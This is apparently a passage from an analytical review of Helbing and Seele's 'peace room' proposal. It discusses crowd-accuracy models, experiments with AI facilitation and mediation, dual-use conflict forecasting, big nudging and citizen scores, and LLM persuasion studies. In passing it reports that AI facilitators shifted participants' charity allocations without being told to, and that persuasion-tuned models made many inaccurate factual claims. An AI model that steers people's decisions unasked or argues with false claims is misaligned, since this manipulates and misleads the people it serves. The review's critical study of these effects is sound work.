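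If every correct vote earns the same amount, almost everyone watches the single most important factor. If the correct voters share a fixed prize, much as in a prediction market, people spread out more. But they still neglect 90 per cent of the factors when there are 10,000, and the crowd is right only about 65 per cent of the time. Spreading people evenly over the factors gives about 80 per cent. Mann and Helbing came close to 100 per cent by rewarding people only when they were right and most of the others were wrong. In a later model, from *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022), even a little competition usually improved on a flat reward.

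This supports premise 4 only if people in the crowd watch different things, because a large and varied crowd is of little use if everyone watches the same thing. Helbing and Seele don't mention this condition. The reward scheme also needs someone to establish afterwards who was right, which is why Mann and Helbing exclude matters of taste and voters' preferences. A peace room would have trouble even with factual forecasts, because if some members warned of a war and governments then prevented it, those members would lose out under a scheme that rewarded accuracy.

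Experiments with real people point the same way. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with one right answer. Each member had facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups, a language model that didn't know the answer summarised the chat, encouraged quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. With this help, 56.5 per cent of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. In an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), AI facilitation brought more information into the discussion but didn't solve the problem of combining it into a decision.

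Dividing money among charities has no right answer, so it is a better test of agreement and fairness. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss how to divide a real donation of $7,200. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement. Participants preferred it anyway, mainly because they found it more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People can evidently trust a process more even as it influences their decisions, so participants' satisfaction wouldn't be enough to show that a peace room is legitimate.

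*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers built to find common ground. Participants write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement and the machine revises it.

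People endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. At first the machine weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it gave minorities extra weight. Some people would call that a defect and others a safeguard. The designers can change the balance by choosing a different voting rule, so they have to decide what is fair before the discussion starts.

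Habermas would probably not approve of using AI to reach consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic named Volpe, who argues that Habermas didn't want deliberation to aim at consensus. On this reading, the exchange of reasons matters more than a statement everyone can sign, and a machine may let people skip that exchange. *Habermolt* (2026) also points out a practical limit. An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to find time to read, write and come back.

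The evidence for better decisions is therefore fairly good for questions whose answers can be checked, but the evidence for legitimacy is weaker. The participants also had little to lose, and none of them had to deliberate with wartime enemies.

According to Helbing and Seele, planners prepare their scenarios long before they need them. A peace room could discuss those plans in advance, when a few months' delay would do no harm. This answers another possible objection, that nobody will have time to convene a citizens' panel once missiles are in the air.

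### Who controls the tools

The tools transfer from war to peace, as premise 5 requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made both the models that played nuclear leaders for Payne and the models that facilitated charity discussions for Parisi and colleagues. In the Baghdad study, an army's own records provided evidence against raids.

The dual-use objection is that tools built for peace could also be used for war. Helbing and colleagues describe a method of forecasting wars from newspapers. It counts weekly reports of tension for 167 countries from 1902 to 2011, and could predict with up to 85 per cent confidence that a war would break out within the next few months. Such a warning would give mediators time to act, but a general staff could also use it to strike first. An army could use a model like the one of Jerusalem to choose which neighbourhoods to raid. Data about individuals would be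 even more dangerous, because attackers could use an app that shows who needs help after an earthquake to find defenceless people.

Changing a room's purpose also doesn't change who controls it. If a defence ministry renamed its war room and invited some NGOs in, it would still own the computers, employ the analysts and decide what the guests could see. It could cite their presence as proof that it had consulted the public. The charity experiments suggest that manipulation would be easy. Their facilitators shifted money between charities without being told to favour one, and a ministry that wanted a particular result could probably influence the outcome more.

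Helbing and Seele can reply that governance, rather than equipment, defines a peace room. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about data, because rules can limit what a room collects. Bhavnani and colleagues needed population figures for each neighbourhood and records of violent incidents, but no profiles of individual residents, so a room doing similar work could avoid collecting profiles that might later be handed over. Even so, a map of where each group lives would help anyone who wanted to drive one of them out.

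The reply is weaker on power, because somebody has to enforce the rules. Supervisors who could only give advice could not stop a government that had decided to use the room for war. They would need the authority to cut off its access to the data and software, and the states with the best equipment would have to agree to grant them that authority.

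## How the proposal relates to Helbing's warnings about digital power

For at least two years before the letter to Nature, Helbing had worried about who controls such tools. His main concern was nudging, or steering people by the way their options are presented. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges everyone in the same way, but an app with data showing that one customer buys chocolate when tired and another when bored can approach each of them at the right moment. Helbing calls this "big nudging" because it relies on big data about each individual.

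### From big nudging to war

In their November 2015 Nature comment, *Build digital democracy*, Helbing and Pournaras warned that big nudging "could eventually create close to totalitarian power". They also argued that even a well-meaning ruler with vast amounts of data, a "wise king", would fail because nobody can determine the one goal to maximise, which could be income per head, sustainability, life expectancy, happiness, power or peace. Suppose a plan would raise average income by 5 per cent and shorten the average life by a month. A computer can recommend or reject it only after somebody has decided what a month of life is worth, and more data won't settle that.

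Helbing and eight co-authors made the case at greater length in the Digital Manifesto, published in German in 2015 and in English in 2017 as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* They explain that manipulation could go unnoticed because a platform tailors its suggestions so closely to each person that people take the resulting decisions for their own. Repetition reinforces what people already believed, and groups with different beliefs gradually stop understanding each other. People also stop searching and deciding independently, as collective intelligence requires them to do. A government could also nudge undecided voters to keep itself in power.

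Their most alarming example is the citizen score, a single number that a state or company uses to rate a person and decide which rights or benefits they get. They wrote that every Chinese citizen would receive one, based on their clicks, political conformity and friends, and that it would affect their access to loans, jobs and travel visas. China hasn't done this on the scale they described. Its social credit system consists mostly of blacklists and company records, although some cities have tried out scores for residents.

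In a section of the manifesto under his own name, Helbing says that big nudging is badly suited to solving problems, because society is too complex to steer like a car and 60 per cent of results in psychology can't be reproduced. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the manifesto, because it makes it less clear how anyone could win an election with big nudging. Big nudging may be bad at solving problems and still win elections, since swinging a few undecided voters is easier than improving a nation's health. But in that case it is a way to win close contests, which is still bad but well short of remote control.

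In a January 2017 essay on the FuturICT blog, Helbing described three possible outcomes. Data-driven fascism would be a "big brother society". Data-driven communism would be a "benevolent dictatorship" that imposes its idea of the good on everyone. Under data-driven feudalism, a "surveillance capitalism" would serve people according to their citizen score.

He also considered large-scale wars "quite likely" and listed possible causes: mass unemployment from automation, nationalism, financial collapse, resource shortages, climate change, cultural or religious clashes, and immature use of social media. To support the last one, he linked the Thirty Years' War to the printing press and the Second World War to radio. The first comparison is weak, since Europeans had been printing with movable type for more than 150 years when the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The list still helps to explain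 the peace room, because most of the causes have little to do with manipulation. People working on them there would need data on harvests, water and debt far more than individuals' browsing histories.

In all these warnings, a few people control the information and choose one goal for everybody else. The benevolent dictatorship is the clearest case, but the closed war room is a smaller example, since its strategists also decide what counts as winning. Helbing and Seele would open the room to more people and consider more goals.

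But a peace room also has a goal, and Helbing and Pournaras include peace among the goals that no ruler should maximise alone. In the simulation of Jerusalem, for example, the least violent future required people to leave their homes. An official mandate for peace could therefore become another single goal, unless the participants are free to say that a particular peace requires too great a sacrifice.

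### The manifesto's principles and the room's features

The manifesto ends with ten principles for a digital society. Most of them have some counterpart among the peace room's six features, but several have none.

| Principle in the manifesto | Closest feature of a peace room |
|---|---|
| 1. Decentralise information systems | None |
| 2. Support informational self-determination and participation | Participation by civil society, but nothing on self-determination |
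| 3. Improve transparency to increase trust | Transparency |
| 4. Reduce distorted and polluted information | Scientific standards |
| 5. Let users control their information filters | None |
| 6. Support social and economic diversity | Many stakeholders and perspectives |
| 7. Help systems and people work together | Interdisciplinary teams, in part |
| 8. Create digital assistants and coordination tools | None, though the room would use AI tools |
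| 9. Support collective intelligence | Participation by civil society |
| 10. Promote responsible behaviour through digital literacy | Ethics experts, but no education for citizens |

The peace room proposal does not include informational self-determination, a person's right to decide who may use data about them and for what. This is surprising, given how much Helbing had written about it.

The missing first principle is a bigger problem, because a room is by nature a central place. Helbing (2017), in *From remote-controlled to self-controlled citizens*, argues that central control can't keep up with a networked world. He says that data doubles every 12 months and processing power every 18 months. At those rates, after three years there would be eight times as much data but only four times as much processing power, so the share of data that can be processed would halve. He concludes that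 many decisions have to be made locally. His example is traffic lights that respond to the vehicles in front of them, which reduce congestion compared with central control.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out a useful central room. A pollster can estimate an election result from a thousand people without processing data on everyone else. A peace room could do the same with food prices or public opinion, as long as it advised people and left the local decisions to them. If it tried to run ports and cities itself, Helbing's own objection would apply.

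The ten principles also lack the peace room's scientific teams, supervision by ethics experts and international mandate. The body of the manifesto supplies some of these, calling for scientific institutions to act as trustees of data and algorithms and for a kind of Hippocratic oath for IT professionals. Helbing adds that anyone who did use big nudging would need a solid scientific basis, transparency, ethical evaluation and democratic control. These correspond to four of the peace room's six features, so he and Seele applied his earlier safeguards for nudging to strategic planning. The essay leaves out two others he had asked for, that users should know about side effects and that the people affected should have the last word.

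### Two kinds of world simulation

In his slides for the United Nations, Helbing puts the peace room between two kinds of world simulation. The first predicts how each person's digital double will behave using machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data without being told what to look for. Whoever runs the simulation can look for the arrangement that scores best on a chosen goal, then send people personalised information to bring it about. Helbing objects that this would produce an "optimal world" based on old thinking, and he and Seele make the same objection to war rooms.

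The second kind uses parametric models, mechanism design and participation. A parametric model is a set of explicit rules with a limited number of adjustable quantities, which usually each have a meaning. In the Jerusalem model, for example, a critic can dispute the level of tension it assumes between two groups. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests produce a good overall result. Mann and Helbing did this when they changed the rewards in their simulated crowd. In a participatory simulation, the people affected would help choose the models, the rules and the goals.

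The peace room belongs with the second kind because of who takes part, but its technology is more mixed. The Globalist essay calls for "big data, artificial and human intelligence", and modern AI is mostly machine learning. Mechanism design also steers people, since changing the rewards changes what they do. But its rules can be public, which lets people object to them. Drivers can object to a higher parking charge at noon if they know about it, but they can't object to an app studying their moods without their knowledge.

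Helbing's 2019 list of proposals shows most clearly what he wants peace rooms to replace. He describes a plan he says "many" people have for managing scarce resources centrally. It would collect data on where all resources are and who uses them, and a world simulator with a digital double of everyone would work out the best course of action. Nudging would then steer people towards it, and a citizen score would punish those who deviated. He offers peace rooms as one alternative, alongside a platform that would give people control over their own digital doubles. So he objects less to the doubles themselves than to other people owning them.

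Some of Helbing's claims in the list go beyond what is known. He compares the British intelligence programme Karma Police to a citizen score, but 2015 news reports based on leaked documents described a system for profiling people's web browsing. Such a profile is intrusive, but it isn't a score used to decide who gets a loan. He also writes that "something like a digital holocaust is conceivable" and cites a "Sentient World" simulation as an example of a simulator with a double of everyone. A double of every living person would require data that no government is known to have, and the case for peace rooms doesn't depend on such a simulator existing.

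### Surveillance for a good purpose

Helbing and Seele had both been attracted to systems like those Helbing warns about. In his 2016 thought experiment, Seele defined his "digital sustainability panopticon" by six criteria. He discussed its totalitarian potential and how it would affect negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others. The abstract also refers to a "paradox of freedom". The phrase usually means that unlimited freedom lets the strong take away the freedom of the weak, as when a factory that nobody inspects poisons the river its neighbours drink from.

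Helbing's FuturICT project, which competed unsuccessfully for €1 billion in EU funding, was meant to model the world from vast amounts of data. Its plans also included a global participatory platform, so Helbing wanted more than a control room for experts. Still, a project that gathered data on the whole world would have been very useful to a "wise king".

A later spin-off, Nervousnet, was more careful about this. According to Helbing, users of its phone app can turn about ten sensors, such as the microphone and light sensor, on or off separately. They also decide how often the phone records and whether the data stay on it or are shared anonymously. He hoped the shared data would become a "CERN for society", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

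The peace room addresses part of the worry about Seele's panopticon and FuturICT. Having outsiders and ethics experts in the room makes it harder for a few people to watch everyone else unseen or to choose a goal on their own. But the six features regulate the people in the room without limiting the data they may collect, so a room with all six could still be used to track the movements of every resident of a city.

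Helbing and Seele could have borrowed Nervousnet's rule that people choose what to share, but according to the manifesto itself, others can often infer the identity of supposedly anonymous users. Voluntary data would also be patchy in a war, because frightened people would switch the app off and armies would never install it. A better rule might be to collect data on companies, prices and the environment by default, and data on individuals only with their consent. This would keep much of what attracted Seele to real-time data without placing citizens under surveillance.

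### How well does personalised persuasion work?

Recent experiments with language models indirectly test the fear of big nudging. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. Some models received the participant's earlier opinion and reasons, and some were trained with nine further facts about participants, such as age and party. Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no version of it added more than 1 point.

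Other methods mattered more. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect by 2.3 points over a basic instruction, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

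An experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) with 900 people seems to suggest the opposite. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4, when it had personal information, had a 64.4 per cent success rate against human persuaders and raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. The two figures express much the same result, because 64.4 to 35.6 is odds of about 1.81 to 1. This compares a machine with personal data to humans without any, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from the data.

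The type of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that many studies use opinions or demographic facts, and that richer traits such as personality may be necessary. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

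*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between the models and humans (about a fiftieth of a standard deviation). But results varied widely between studies, and only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalisation.

Repeated contact might matter more than a single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Some models had information about the participant from a survey or earlier conversations. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. But personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information,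 so it could still help a company gather more data.

None of these experiments directly tests big nudging. Helbing writes that companies hold 3,000 to 5,000 pieces of data about each person, far more than the few facts Hackenburg and colleagues used. A nudge can also work without argument, through the order of search results or the timing of an offer. Helbing's fear remains reasonable, but the evidence so far suggests that detailed knowledge of a person adds less to persuasion than he assumed, at least in political conversations.

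If a model's persuasiveness depends more on its training than on personal files about its audience, privacy rules alone won't protect voters or the members of a peace room. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so the danger isn't confined to "digital super powers". A peace room that used a language model to brief its members would need people to check the model's factual claims, particularly when it made many.

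### Helbing's later positions

Helbing's more recent work pursues the peace room's aims under other names. In *Democracy by Design*, Helbing, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) place their work in "computational diplomacy", the use of computational methods to analyse and resolve diplomatic problems. The introduction doesn't mention peace rooms, but the approach is close to the second kind of world simulation. Researchers would use models to explore "what if" scenarios and test new rules for how people interact. When two designs work about equally well, designers should choose the one more compatible with the values they want to protect. The paper's list of values includes peace, privacy and self-determination, which fills the gap in the peace room's six features.

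*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a 34-chapter handbook that Helbing co-edited, still contains the old warnings. The editors write that no established science can determine which goal to optimise for a society, and they question whether autonomous weapons make societies safer. They also worry that systems built for prediction could sideline diplomacy, which often replaces a likely bad solution with a possible better one. That last concern is a more careful version of the claim that a data-driven war room will suggest war again.

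They no longer propose a single room as the answer. The handbook covers fairer voting methods, AI-assisted deliberation and communities that govern themselves, and one chapter, by Banerjee and colleagues, examines how self-organised volunteers can outperform a traditional crisis response. This approach is closer to the manifesto's first principle than the peace room was, but it leaves open who would bring hostile governments together, since volunteers and local communities can rarely do so.
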